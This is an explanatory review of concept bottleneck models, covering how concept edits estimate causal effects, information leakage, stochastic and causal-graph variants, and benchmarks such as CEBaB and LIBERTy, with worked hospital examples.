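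Their network predicts a multivariate normal distribution over the concepts' logits, with a mean μ for each concept and a covariance matrix Σ that describes how the concepts vary together given the image. When a user corrects concept 1 by moving its logit to η1′, the mean for concept 2 becomes

μ2 + (Σ21/Σ11) · (η1′ − μ1)

Suppose both logits have variance 1 and their covariance is 0.8. The model's initial mean logits are −1 for the effusion and −0.5 for the collapsed lung. If the correction moves the effusion's logit to 2, the mean logit for the collapsed lung rises by 0.8 × 3 = 2.4, to 1.9. The probability of a collapsed lung, computed at the mean logit, rises from 38% to 87%.

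The size of this update depends on η1′. Koh and colleagues set a concept to "present" by using the 95th percentile. If the model's original logit was already above that percentile, the correction would lower it and push the related concepts in the wrong direction. Vandenhirtz and colleagues instead search a 99% confidence region around the prediction for the value that makes the corrected concept most likely, and allow only moves in the right direction.

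A covariance matrix is symmetric, so correcting the lung also changes the model's estimate for the effusion. This is right for a correction but wrong for a "what if" question about the lung, where a stochastic model that had learned the hospital's dependence perfectly would give 0.425 instead of 0.30. The model needs no causal graph, and hidden common causes of the concepts don't harm its corrections, because a correlation is evidence whatever produced it, provided it also holds for new patients.

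Before users corrected any concepts, modelling the correlations changed accuracy little. The stochastic model identified the species in 69.9% of the bird photographs, compared with 67.7% for a plain bottleneck with yes-or-no concepts. As users made corrections, its accuracy rose faster than the other models', especially when they corrected only a few concepts. An earlier design that predicts each concept from the preceding ones also captures dependence, but it took about 15 times as long to make predictions.

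*Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) adds the same kind of normal distribution to an existing bottleneck model without retraining it from scratch. Its edits also work by conditioning, so they have the same problem with "what if" questions.

### Updating along a model's own arrows

A causal graph lets an edit change the effects of a concept without changing its causes. In *Causal Concept Graph Models*, Dominici, Barbiero and colleagues (2024) object to plain bottlenecks' assumptions that concepts don't depend on one another and that every concept directly causes the prediction. Their model has two copies of each concept. It predicts the first copy from the input, and the second from the first copies of the other concepts and a hidden factor specific to that concept. After a do-intervention on a concept, the change passes along the model's arrows.

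These arrows describe how the model makes its predictions, which may not match cause and effect in the world. Dominici and colleagues give the example of a model that infers smoking from lung cancer and then predicts heart attacks from smoking. It may predict well even though smoking causes lung cancer. Editing lung cancer would then change the model's value for smoking, and the result would describe the model correctly but be wrong about a patient.

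In the hospital example, a graph with an arrow from effusion to collapsed lung gives the right "what if" answers, 0.38 for the effusion and 0.30 for the lung. A graph with the arrow reversed fits the records on the two concepts equally well but gives different answers. It gives 0.20 for the effusion, because editing the effusion no longer changes the lung, and 0.425 for the lung, because editing the lung also changes the effusion.

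### A graph meant to match the world

*Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* tries to find the correct causal arrows between concepts. A search algorithm finds graphs that fit the data and leaves an arrow's direction open where the data can't determine it. A large language model with access to relevant documents is then queried ten times about each open case, and the majority answer is used. In the finished model, each concept's value is a weighted sum of its direct causes' values, and a neural network sets the weights separately for each input.

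The paper checked the graphs on data simulated from public networks with known arrows. For a small network about lung disease with 8 arrows, the search made 3 mistakes and the language model reduced them to 1. For a protein-signalling network with 17 arrows, the mistakes fell from 17 to 7. For a weather network with 66 arrows, the search made 22 mistakes, and the language model did not change that total. These networks are standard test cases, so the language model may have seen them in training, and the graphs could be worse in an unfamiliar field.

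The paper's claim that ground-truth corrections are a special case of do-interventions is true of the model's equations but a poor rule for what a correction should do. Setting a concept to the value it already has changes nothing about the patient, whereas learning that value should change the doctor's beliefs about its causes. With the blurred film, treating the correction "collapsed lung" as a do-intervention gives a predicted risk of death of 50%, but 55% of patients with a collapsed lung die. Treating "no collapse" the same way gives 20%, when the true rate is 12.5%.

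The paper's main test of corrections was unlikely to reveal this loss, because it corrected concepts from the top of the graph downwards and measured accuracy only on variables further down. Once all the causes of a concept have their true values, nothing above it needs updating when it is corrected. In that test, the model gained more accuracy from fewer corrections than the other models did.

The paper also objects that stochastic models spread spurious correlations, which is a fair criticism when correlations change after training. In one experiment, all the odd digits were green in training, but the even digits were green at test time. After users corrected which digit the image showed, the graph-based model classified about 90% of the digits correctly as odd or even, the largest improvement of any model tested. The search had linked colour to oddness, but the language model had removed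 the link. Conditioning uses more of the available evidence, but a causal graph helps avoid relying on correlations that no longer hold.

A test about hiring shows how a graph can block an effect. It used celebrity photographs with two invented attributes. "Qualified" reflected a manager's bias towards attractive applicants, and "should be hired" depended on being qualified and having a pointy nose. Attractiveness could therefore affect hiring only through "qualified", so fixing "qualified" should reduce the effect of attractiveness to zero. With "qualified" fixed, the effect was 0.0% in the graph-based model, but in a plain bottleneck with a linear outcome predictor it rose from 12.3% to 21.9%.

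The zero follows from the graph, which has no other path from attractiveness to hiring. A plain outcome predictor could also reach zero if it had the true concept values and fit the data perfectly, because attractiveness adds no information about hiring once the other two attributes are known. Its 21.9% probably comes from errors in the predicted concepts, which leave attractiveness useful for predicting who is qualified.

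Updating the other concepts also requires assuming that they share no hidden cause with the edited concept, which the plain edit can do without. Suppose a hidden condition causes both effusions and collapsed lungs but affects death in no other way. The plain edit still gives the correct direct effect, 0.20, because it holds the lung fixed. If draining the effusion would lower the rate of collapse by only 0.4, and the hidden condition accounts for the other 0.2 of the difference in collapse rates, the true total effect is 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.32. A graph-based model fitted to the records would still give 0.38. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* leaves hidden confounders to future work.

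### Mixing the image with the graph

A model also has to combine the graph with what the image shows. *Causal Neural Probabilistic Circuits* assumes that the developer knows the graph, that it has no unobserved confounders, that the concepts contain everything in the image that is relevant to the outcome, and that the outcome causes none of the concepts. Even under these assumptions, the model can't generally compute the probability of each combination of concepts given both the image and the intervention, because that would require knowing how interventions change images.

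The paper therefore mixes two distributions. One comes from the neural network after a plain edit. The other comes from the causal graph, which updates the effects of the edited concept but does not use the image. The model raises the first to the power 1 − α and the second to the power α, multiplies them, and rescales the product so that the probabilities sum to one. When α = 0, the result is the same as a plain edit.

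For a single yes-or-no concept, this is a weighted average of log-odds, with weight α on the graph's prediction. With the blurred film, the network gives a 60% chance of a collapsed lung, and the graph gives 30% once the effusion is gone. The mixture gives 51% at α = 0.3 and 33% at α = 0.9. The estimated effect of setting the effusion to 1 rather than 0 is 0.26 at α = 0.3 and 0.37 at α = 0.9, so it depends on a weight chosen in the paper for accuracy after corrections.

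The mixing also affects concepts that should stay the same. Suppose a clear film gives a 99% chance of an effusion, compared with the hospital average of 50%. Editing the collapsed lung with α = 0.9 lowers that chance to 61%, even though the collapsed lung doesn't cause the effusion. A user can avoid part of this problem by comparing two edited predictions, one with the lung collapsed and one without, instead of an edited prediction and the original. Both predictions then include the same shift in the effusion, and at this hospital the contrast between them is 0.30.

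In the paper's experiments, users always corrected concepts to their true values. On images like those in training, all the models performed similarly. When the test images were turned upside down, concept accuracy fell from over 92% to below 20% in a task about adding two digits. With one corrected concept, the new model led the next best by 23%. On celebrity photographs, it led by 24% with two corrections. These results show that a known graph is useful when the network can no longer predict concepts accurately from the image. They don't test "what if" answers, which would require users to enter false values.

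The table compares the approaches on the blurred film. Each figure is the predicted risk with the concept set to 1 minus the predicted risk with it set to 0, assuming each model has learned its parts perfectly.

| Approach | Editing the effusion | Editing the collapsed lung |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer to "what if" | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| Correct answer after a correction | 0.38 | 0.425 |
| Plain bottleneck | 0.20 | 0.30 |
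| Stochastic bottleneck | 0.38 | 0.425 |
| Graph with the right arrow | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| Graph with the arrow reversed | 0.20 | 0.425 |
| Mixture with α = 0.9 | 0.37 | 0.30 |

### Which models give a definite answer

The total effect of 0.38 is an average over all patients. For a patient whose film clearly shows both an effusion and a collapsed lung, the effect of draining the fluid can't be determined exactly, even with unlimited data and the correct graph. Lungs collapse in 90% of patients with fluid and 30% of patients without it, but we can't tell from the data how many patients' lungs would collapse either way. Among patients with both conditions, the share whose lung would have collapsed without the fluid could be from 0.2/0.9 = 22% to 0.3/0.9 = 33%. Draining would therefore lower their average risk from 0.60 to between 0.17 and 0.20.

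Hwang and colleagues studied the same problem for a model's predictions. They call a class of models causally interpretable for a question if any two models in the class that agree on all the observed data also give the same answer to that question. In their example, a model classifies a face as attractive if the person is smiling or has high cheekbones. Given a photograph of a smiling man with high cheekbones, the question is whether the model would still classify him as attractive if he had not been smiling.

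Two versions of how smiling affects cheekbones can fit the same data. In both, 60% of people who smile have high cheekbones, as do 30% of those who don't. In the first version, separate random factors determine a person's cheekbones with and without a smile, so a smiling man with high cheekbones would still have them without the smile with probability 0.3. In the second, the same factor applies in both cases, and the probability is 0.5. The model would therefore still call him attractive with probability 0.3 or 0.5, depending on the version. A plain edit removes the smile and leaves the cheekbones high, so it gives a probability of 1, which is wrong in both versions.

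Their main theorem is that the answer is definite if and only if the model uses no unedited concept that is an effect of an edited one. The question about smiling has a definite answer for a model that uses smiling and gender, but not for one that also uses cheekbones. Such questions never have a definite answer for models that take the image itself as an input, because changing a concept changes the image.

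When the condition holds, the answer is

Σ_t P(Ŷ | new values of W, values in t of the other concepts) · P(t | x)

where t runs over the possible values of the concepts in T. This is a plain concept edit, averaged over the model's uncertainty about the concepts in the image. In models that meet the condition, then, a plain edit gives the concept-to-prediction effect, provided the model estimates the concept probabilities correctly.

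Any list of questions has a single largest set of concepts that the model may use, and adding questions can only shrink it. The paper's example appears to contain a mistake. For a model that uses gender, smiling and cheekbones, it lists changing gender and smiling together as a question with a definite answer. By the theorem, this question has no definite answer, but changing smiling and cheekbones together does.

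Dropping concepts usually lowers accuracy. Hwang and colleagues measured this on 60,000 images of coloured digits, some with a bar at the top. Whether the digit was high or low affected whether there was a bar, and the label depended on all three features plus some noise. Given the equations that generated the data, the best possible accuracy is 90% with all three features, 85% with digit and colour, and 69% with the digit alone. The model with all three was the most accurate in their test, but its estimates of the effect of changing the digit were far off. The models without the bar estimated this effect correctly. All the models correctly estimated the effect of changing the colour, which has no effect on the other features.

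Hwang and colleagues also asked whether people in celebrity photographs would look more attractive if they smiled. A model that used smiling and gender consistently predicted that they would, which Hwang and colleagues point out matches common sense. Models that also used cheekbones or an open mouth often did not. The digit experiment is much stronger evidence, because nobody knows the true answers for real faces.

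At the hospital, following the theorem means removing the collapsed lung from the model. The outcome predictor then learns risks of 0.57 with an effusion and 0.19 without one, and its mean squared error rises from 0.186 to 0.200. Editing the effusion now changes the predicted risk by 0.38, which is the true total effect because this hospital has no hidden confounders. That isn't the effect for a patient with both conditions, whose risk would fall by 0.40 to 0.43. The model gives a single number because it leaves out the lung, so that number doesn't establish what would happen to this patient.

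The drawback is greater if users want to change any concept on the list, one at a time. Under the theorem, the model can then use only concepts that no other concept on the list causes. At the hospital, only the effusion qualifies. Changing the collapsed lung would therefore have no effect on the model's prediction, although a collapsed lung raises the patient's risk of death by 0.30.

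## Concepts predicted from the input

The S-learner assumes that the treatment is observed, but a deployed concept bottleneck model has only a predicted treatment. How much this distorts an edit depends mainly on which concept values the developer used to train the outcome predictor.

### What the outcome predictor learns from

Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the concept predictor g and the outcome predictor f:

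- Independent training fits f to the true concept labels and g to the inputs, separately. Only when the model is in use does f receive g's predictions.
- Sequential training fits g first and then fits f to g's predictions.
- Joint training fits both at once, minimising the outcome error plus λ times the concept error. A small λ lets training alter the concept values in whatever way improves the outcome prediction.

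With unlimited data, independent training gives f(c, r) = E[Y | C = c, R = r], as the derivation of the do-intervention requires. Errors in g don't change f. But if the edited concept's effect depends on the other concepts, a wrong value for one of those can make the edit estimate the effect for a different group of patients.

Sequential training gives the average outcome among cases with the same predicted concepts, E[Y | ĉ]. Joint training does too, but it also shapes ĉ to predict Y.

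Developers have a reason to prefer joint training, which had a species error rate of 19.9% on the bird task, compared with 24.0% for independent and 24.3% for sequential training. On the knee task, independent training did slightly worse than the other two, but it had the lowest error once Koh and colleagues had replaced all ten concepts with their true values, which its outcome predictor had been trained on.

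### Noise in a concept

Suppose the concept is the volume of fluid in litres, X, and the risk of death rises by β per litre. The model's estimate is W = X + e, where the error e averages zero and is independent of X and of everything else that affects the outcome. A regression of Y on W then has the slope

Cov(W, Y)/Var(W) = β · Var(X)/(Var(X) + Var(e))

The fraction is the reliability ratio, which *Regression dilution bias* defines as the variance of the true values divided by the variance of the observed ones. If the true volumes have variance 1 and the errors have variance 0.25, the ratio is 0.8, and an effect of 0.10 per litre appears as 0.08, a bias that more training cases don't remove.

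Including other concepts makes this worse. If accurately measured concepts explain three quarters of the variation in fluid volume, only 0.25 of its variance remains for estimating the effect. The noise variance is still 0.25, so the ratio falls to 0.25/(0.25 + 0.25) = 0.5.

Noise in one of the other concepts can instead make an effect look too large. At the heart-failure hospital, suppose the developer adds heart failure as a predicted concept that is wrong at random for 10% of patients, and trains f on those predictions. This concept adjusts for heart failure no better than the "enlarged heart" sign did, so editing the effusion gives an estimated effect of 0.21 instead of 0.10.

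The formula applies when the estimates scatter around the truth, and such error shrinks the slope. Sometimes the truth scatters around the estimates instead, which epidemiologists call Berkson error. *Shared Dosimetry Error in Epidemiological Dose-Response Analyses* explains that this leaves the slope of a linear model unbiased. *Measurement error in time-series analysis* gives an example in which researchers assign the average radon level for an area to people there who have no measurement of their own.

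A well-trained concept predictor should be closer to this second case, because its output approximates the average concept value among similar films. Suppose g correctly assigns a 0.9 probability of an effusion to half of all films and 0.1 to the other half. If an effusion adds 0.10 to the risk of death and the films contain no other information about that risk, the two groups' death rates differ by 0.08. If f is trained on these probabilities, it learns a slope of 0.08/0.8 = 0.10, so editing the concept from 0 to 1 gives the correct effect. If the developer rounds the probabilities to 0 and 1 before training f, the same edit gives 0.08.

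On the knee task, the average correlation between predicted and true concepts was about 0.85. If the errors were of the first kind, the reliability ratio would be the square of this correlation, 0.72, and the effect of a single concept would shrink by over a quarter. The actual loss was probably smaller, since Koh and colleagues trained g to minimise squared error.

### Errors that carry another cause

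A film that shows an effusion also shows much else about the patient, so a concept predictor's mistakes are rarely random. At the heart-failure hospital, the risk of death is 0.1 + 0.1·C + 0.4·U, and an f trained on true effusion labels gives an effect of 0.34 because of confounding. Suppose g predicts effusion as yes or no, with errors for 10% of patients, and f is trained on those predictions.

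If the mistakes are random, the edit gives 0.8 × 0.34 = 0.27. Suppose instead that g predicts an effusion for every patient with heart failure and makes no other mistakes, which again makes it wrong for 10% of patients. Of the 6,000 patients with a predicted effusion, 3,100 die, and of the other 4,000, 400 die, so the edit gives 0.52 − 0.10 = 0.42.

The predicted concept now carries information about heart failure, which is leakage. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) distinguishes extra information about the outcome from extra information about other concepts. It measures both by mutual information, which is how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. In the example, the predicted effusion provides 0.15 bits of information about death, while the true effusion provides 0.09. The model therefore leaks by this measure even though it passes on only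 yes-or-no values, and the paper holds that such models cannot leak by definition.

Graded scores leave more room for leakage. Suppose the film shows heart failure clearly but never shows the fluid itself. Then g can at best predict an effusion with probability 0.8 for patients with heart failure and 0.2 for the rest. These probabilities are perfectly calibrated, but the risk is 0.58 in the first group and 0.12 in the second, so moving the concept from 0.2 to 0.8 changes the prediction by 0.46. Such leakage doesn't require joint training. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) found it in sequentially trained models, even when the concepts had nothing to do with the task.

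### A score that contains the whole risk

Under joint training, g can reduce prediction error by leaking other information into the effusion score. In an extreme case, the score could become s = 0.1·C + 0.4·U, with f(s) = 0.1 + s. The model then predicts every patient's risk exactly. Its mean squared error is 0.173, compared with 0.199 for the best model that uses only the true effusion. The score also appears to measure effusion well, because it ranks a random patient with an effusion above a random patient without one 96% of the time.

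A user can't set such a score to "present" by entering 1. Under the percentile rule of Koh and colleagues, the user enters the score's 5th or 95th percentile instead. At this hospital, 40% of patients have neither condition and 40% have both, so the two percentiles are 0 and 0.5. Switching between them moves the prediction by 0.50, while the effect of the effusion is 0.10, because the edit overwrites the heart failure as well as the effusion.

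| Patients | Share | Score s | Prediction | Prediction after a user enters the true effusion value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion and heart failure | 40% | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Effusion only | 10% | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Heart failure only | 10% | 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Neither | 40% | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

If a doctor merely confirms the effusion in a patient without heart failure, the predicted risk triples. Over all patients, entering the true values raises the mean squared error from 0.173 to 0.205. Koh and colleagues saw a similar effect on the knee task, where replacing predicted concepts with true ones slightly increased the error of the joint model with λ = 0.01.

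They suspected that the percentile rule partly caused the weak corrections on the bird task. Corrections worked better when f received probabilities instead of unbounded scores, but the error before any correction rose from 19.9% to 22.4%.

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, raise the deeper objection that the concept alone doesn't determine the score, so no single score can stand for "present". By Bayes' rule, each concept value has a distribution of scores. In the table, patients with an effusion have an average score of 0.42 and patients without one 0.08. If scores were drawn from those two distributions instead of set using percentiles, changing the concept from absent to present would raise the average prediction by 0.34. Drawing scores this way removes the 0.16 that the leakage added but not the 0.24 due to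 confounding.

### Leakage that adjusts for a missing cause

Leakage can also improve an edit, if the information about the missing cause reaches f through something the edit leaves alone. Suppose the hospital's list includes "healed rib fracture", which has no connection with effusions, heart failure or death, and joint training makes that concept's score t carry heart failure. In the extreme case,

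f = 0.1 + 0.1·C + 0.4·t

Editing the effusion now gives 0.10, the true effect, because t holds heart failure fixed. Editing the rib fracture from 0 to 1 gives 0.40, although its true effect is zero.

Hybrid models, which add unlabelled variables for the missing information, avoid giving it a misleading name. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that models need some leakage because real concept lists are rarely complete. The paper calls leakage benign when it meets two conditions:

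- Sufficiency: the part of the representation that an edit leaves alone carries all the information about the outcome that the input has and the true concepts lack.
- Localisation: with that part held fixed, the editable part is as informative about the outcome as the true concept is when the other true concepts are held fixed.

Localisation can conflict with adjusting for a confounder. At the heart-failure hospital, the effusion provides 0.09 bits of information about death on its own, but only 0.007 bits once heart failure is known. A hybrid model whose extra variable is exactly heart failure would therefore fail the second condition, although editing its effusion concept gives the correct 0.10. The conditions may serve Espinosa Zarlenga's goal of accurate models that users can correct, but "benign" does not mean causally valid.

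### Accuracy after corrections

Recent studies of leakage mostly measure a model's prediction accuracy after users correct its concepts. This does not test causal validity, because a correction leaves the patient's condition unchanged. The studies do show how often leakage occurs and how it affects corrections.

Almudévar and colleagues measured leakage on five image datasets by withholding some attributes from the concept list and checking how much of the remaining uncertainty about them the model's concept scores removed. For attributes relevant to the task, a standard bottleneck's scores removed 28% of that uncertainty on images of a robot arm's objects and 18% on drawn 3D shapes, but under 4% on birds. The scores also retained information about attributes irrelevant to the task. Their remedy penalises any part of a score that the concept's label can't predict. At its strongest setting,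 it eliminated leakage on the robot-arm and 3D-shape datasets but reduced it only slightly on everyday photographs.

Removing the leakage lowered accuracy wherever the concepts predicted the answer poorly. On the robot-arm images, task accuracy fell from 99.9% to 24.9%. Almudévar and colleagues say this drop shouldn't count against the method, because the concepts alone were never enough to reach 99.9%. On the everyday photographs and the bird images, standard models could get worse as users corrected more concepts, while the penalised models generally improved.

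Their claim that the penalty restores the validity of causal analyses of a concept is too strong. Even a perfectly clean effusion score would only lower the edit's estimate at the heart-failure hospital from 0.50 to 0.34, which still includes the confounding.

Espinosa Zarlenga accepts the leakage but adds a training penalty on the outcome error when every concept is set to its true value. On a bird task with only 22 concepts, a hybrid model with 500 unlabelled variables then identified 73.3% of the birds, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained model. The hybrid model predicted the concepts about as well and gained more from corrections.

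The hybrid's concept weights were also similar to the independent model's. For each species, an average of 4.3 of the five largest weights matched, nearly the same as between two independent models trained from different random starts (4.5). This is reassuring about how the hybrid uses the concepts for prediction, but not about causal effects, because the independent model's weights are themselves biased when there is a hidden confounder.

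The penalty also doesn't force the model to use a concept. If the unlabelled variable z equals 0.1·C + 0.4·U, the predictor f = 0.1 + z is as accurate as possible before and after every correction, and editing the effusion doesn't change the prediction. Espinosa Zarlenga expects training to avoid such solutions because neural networks tend to learn simpler ones. The experiments are consistent with that expectation but don't establish it.

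*Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) uses a test with controlled concepts, in which a known rule sorts cartoon robots into two types by features such as head or foot shape. With the right concepts, perfect corrections raised a standard bottleneck's accuracy from 84.5% to 92.0%, compared with 88% for an ordinary neural network. When an image-and-text model supplied the concept labels, the same corrections lowered accuracy from 71.9% to 53.6%.

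To find out why, they "corrected" each model with its own answers by rounding its concept predictions to yes or no. This changed none of the yes-or-no answers, yet accuracy fell by a similar amount in the models with automated concepts. Those models had been relying on information in the exact scores, which any correction erases. The same problem appears in the table above, where confirming an effusion moves the risk from 0.20 to 0.60.

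Another of their experiments shows that accuracy is a poor guide to a concept's effect. Having knees makes a robot less likely to be of one type, but the concept predictor could detect knees no better than chance. Forcing the weight on knees to zero, which is wrong under the known rule, made the model more accurate before any concepts were corrected. But correcting every concept then raised accuracy by only 1 to 2 percentage points, compared with about 8 without the constraint.

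Users rarely correct every concept, and Verghese and colleagues proved that correcting only some of them can do arbitrarily large harm, even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency very nearly holds. This can happen in a hybrid model if its unlabelled variables compensate for the concept predictor's mistakes. Suppose the concept predictor g misses an effusion, and an unlabelled variable adds the missing 0.1 to the predicted risk. When a doctor corrects the concept, the model counts the effusion twice, and the predicted risk is 0.1 too high.

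They tested 80 sets of 50 bird concepts, correcting the concepts in 512 random orders. Espinosa Zarlenga's penalty made the fully corrected models slightly better than the uncorrected ones on average. But in 91.2% of the orders, the error still rose above its starting level at some point. Adding a second penalty, on any single correction that increases the error, reduced that share to 51.4% and cut the average worst increase in error by 93%. Task accuracy stayed at about 78% throughout.

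## Tests of concept effects against known counterfactuals

A researcher can measure the concept-to-prediction effect by running the model twice, once on the original input and once on a changed one. For the patient whose second film showed a drainage tube, the concept edit gave an effect of 0.08 and the second film gave 0.03, so the edit overestimated the effect by 0.05. This comparison doesn't require assuming ignorability, because the outcome is the model's output, which researchers can observe for both inputs.

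No such comparison is possible for death within 30 days, because a doctor can't both drain a patient's fluid and leave it. A randomised trial could estimate the average effect, but it would mean experimenting on patients rather than on a model.

Running the model twice still requires a second input, the one that would have existed if the concept had been different. This input is hard to produce for a chest X-ray, but a person can make one for a short text by rewriting it.

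### Restaurant reviews with one aspect changed

Abraham and colleagues describe CEBaB, their collection of rewritten restaurant reviews, as the first large benchmark of this kind for natural text. The 2,299 original reviews came from OpenTable, a restaurant-booking site. Each rewrite had one goal, such as making the review positive about the food, making it negative about the food, or removing any opinion of the food. Five workers then labelled every aspect of every text, and in 99% of the rewrites the majority label matched the goal.

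Two texts form a pair if they come from the same review and their labels differ for only one aspect. The training set in the main experiments has 1,755 texts, only one from each group of a review and its rewrites, so that a classifier cannot learn the effects by comparing texts within a group.

The rewrites are noisy, so even a perfect explanation method would not match every one exactly. In 176 cases, two rewrites started from the same review and had the same goal. Abraham and colleagues report that readers usually rated the two within one star of each other.

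Write N(x) for the classifier's output on a review x, which is a list of probabilities, one for each star rating. If x′ is the rewritten review, the individual causal concept effect is

N(x′) − N(x)

An explanation method has to estimate this list of differences without access to x′. Its error is the distance between its estimate and the measured difference, averaged over all pairs. Abraham and colleagues use three distances:

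- Straight-line distance reflects both the direction and the size of the effect.
- Cosine distance reflects only the direction. It is 0 if the estimate and the true effect point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they are opposite.
- Norm difference compares only the sizes.

Suppose a classifier gives the review with the excellent lobster probabilities of 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.1 for one to five stars, and gives the version with terrible lobster 0.2, 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. The effect is the change in these probabilities, (0.2, 0.4, −0.1, −0.4, −0.1), which has a length of 0.62. An estimate half as large in every entry has a cosine distance of 0 and scores 0.31 on the other two measures. An estimate with every sign reversed has a norm difference of 0 even though every entry is wrong, so one distance isn't enough.

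### How the S-learner compared

The baseline in CEBaB is a simple form of matching. It finds another review whose predicted labels match those the rewritten review should have, then subtracts the classifier's output on the original from its output on that review. CONEXP is simpler and compares the classifier's average output on all reviews with the new concept value to its average output on all reviews with the old one. ConceptSHAP, like TCAV, uses directions in the classifier's activations. INLP and CausaLM remove a concept from the internal representation of the text.

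These are Abraham and colleagues' scores for the language model BERT with five star ratings as classes. Lower is better.

| Method | Straight-line | Cosine | Norm difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-learner | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| INLP | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Matching baseline | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| CONEXP | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| TCAV | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| CausaLM | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| Random guess | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
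| ConceptSHAP | 1.25 | 1.11 | 0.56 |

Most methods did not beat the baseline. The main exception was the S-learner, which had a lower Euclidean error than the baseline for all four classifiers in the five-class task. The baseline estimated the size of the effect more accurately for three of the four, probably because it uses the classifier's actual output on one review, while the S-learner averages over reviews with the same labels, which smooths its estimates.

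An error of 0.74 is large. A method that always estimated zero effect would have a straight-line error equal to the average length of the true effects, which is probably about 0.8, judging from TCAV's scores. TCAV has a cosine distance of 1.00 and nearly equal scores on the other two measures, as would be expected if its estimates were close to zero. The S-learner's error was therefore only about a tenth lower than if it had always estimated zero. With two classes instead of five, the S-learner did no better than TCAV. Both scored 0.31 for BERT, compared with 0.19 for the baseline.

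However, this measure can give the S-learner a poor score even when its estimate is exactly right, because the S-learner estimates the average effect among cases with the same concept values, not each case's own effect. Suppose that, among reviews with the same concept values, worse service completely flips a two-class prediction in 20% and does nothing in the rest. The average effect is a change of 0.2 in each probability. Reporting this average for every review gives an average straight-line error of 0.45, while always reporting zero gives only 0.28.

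Comparing CONEXP with the S-learner gives a rough idea of how much of the error comes from correlated concepts, because CONEXP ignores the other three aspects and the S-learner adjusts for them. For BERT, the adjustment cut the straight-line error by 10% with five classes, 14% with three and 39% with two. Correlation between aspects clearly distorts a naive comparison, but it can't account for much of the S-learner's remaining error unless the classifier also responds to things that correlate with an aspect but aren't among the four labels. More of the remaining error probably comes from differences in wording, since "the pasta was a bit cold" and "the food was disgusting" are both labeled negative for food. Mistakes in the predicted labels also add to the error.

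### Training on pairs

Wu and colleagues got much lower errors with Causal Proxy Models. A proxy model starts as a copy of the classifier and trains on two tasks. The first is to reproduce the classifier's output on ordinary reviews. The second is to predict the classifier's output on a rewritten review, given the original and a description of the change, such as "food becomes negative".

One version of the proxy supplies the description by adding a special token to the end of the review. The other reserves part of the network's internal activations for each concept and replaces that part with the corresponding activations from another review that has the desired value. To train this second version, Wu and colleagues penalise any difference between its output after the replacement and the classifier's output on the rewritten text. This pushes the network to store the information it uses about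 each concept in the part reserved for that concept.

For BERT, the straight-line error fell from 0.74 for the S-learner to 0.45 for either version of the proxy. More data doesn't explain the drop, because the S-learner's error only fell to 0.73 when Wu and colleagues added the same rewritten reviews to its training data. The S-learner treats each rewritten review as another row of four labels and an output, so it can't use the fact that two rows came from the same text. The proxy trains on the original and the rewrite as a pair. Apart from the changed aspect, the two reviews are roughly the same, even in features the labels leave out, so those features don't confound the difference in output. The proxy also takes the full text as input, so it can estimate different effects for two reviews with the same labels.

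Pairs made without human rewrites help to separate these advantages. Wu and colleagues paired each review with a different one that had the same labels except on the target aspect. This gave them 74,574 pairs, compared with 19,684 from human rewrites, but the error for BERT with the special-token version was 0.63. These pairs match only on the recorded aspects, which are also all that the S-learner adjusts for. Better control of hidden features therefore can't explain the improvement from 0.74 to 0.63, but it may explain much of the further improvement to 0.45.

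That last step has another possible explanation. The same pool of workers wrote the rewrites for training and testing, so a proxy could partly be learning how these people edit. Abraham and colleagues found that a classifier could barely tell workers apart by their texts, but that does not rule out shared habits. Wu and colleagues also got good results by having the large language model GPT-3 write the changed review and then running the classifier on it. The error of this method was 0.48 for the classifier RoBERTa.

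### Counterfactuals from known equations

Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) argue in *LIBERTy* that human rewrites are an imperfect stand-in for the texts that would have existed if the concept had been different. A person rewriting a text edits its words, but a real change to one concept may alter others before the text is written. On this view, CEBaB partly measures how well a method imitates human editing.

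Their alternative is to invent the world. They write a structural causal model of the concepts and have the language model GPT-4o turn the resulting values into a text. GPT-4o also receives a persona, which supplies personal details, and a template, which supplies a narrative structure. To produce a counterfactual, they

1. keep the noise values, persona and template of the original text,
2. set one concept to a new value,
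3. recompute every concept that depends on it, and
4. have GPT-4o write the text again, with randomness switched off.

In the first of three datasets, a classifier predicts from an interview whether a nurse will face violence at work. In the second, it diagnoses migraine, sinusitis or influenza from a post on a medical forum. In the third, it grades job applicants from personal statements. The texts average over 300 words, and each dataset has roughly 900 to 1,300 test pairs.

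One of their examples shows what step 3 adds. They change a nurse from a man to a woman, and her department changes from psychiatry to intensive care. The equation for department is

0.5·G + 0.4·R + 0.4 + noise

rounded to a whole number from 0 to 3, where G is 1 for a man and R is a numerical code for race, 0 for this nurse. If the noise is 0.7, the result is 1.6 for a man, which rounds to 2 (psychiatry), and 1.1 for a woman, which rounds to 1 (intensive care). Gender and department each have a weight of 0.5 in the equation for violence, so the violence score before rounding falls by 0.5 because of gender and by another 0.5 because of the department. A concept edit that changes the gender and leaves the department alone would capture only half of this.

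So the reference effects in LIBERTy are total effects, while a rewrite that changes one aspect and preserves the rest gives a direct effect. The two are equal if the concepts don't influence one another. If they do, part of the disagreement between the two benchmarks comes from measuring different quantities, not from bad editing.

Toker and colleagues tested eight explanation methods on five models. They measure error as the mean of CEBaB's three distances. They also report order-faithfulness, which is how often a method correctly identifies, for each class, which of two concept changes to the same text raises that class's probability more. The table gives the averages for the seven methods that explain individual predictions.

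| Method | Error | Order-faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Matching on a network fine-tuned to predict the outcome | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Matching on concept probabilities | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Matching on concept labels | 0.45 | 0.69 |
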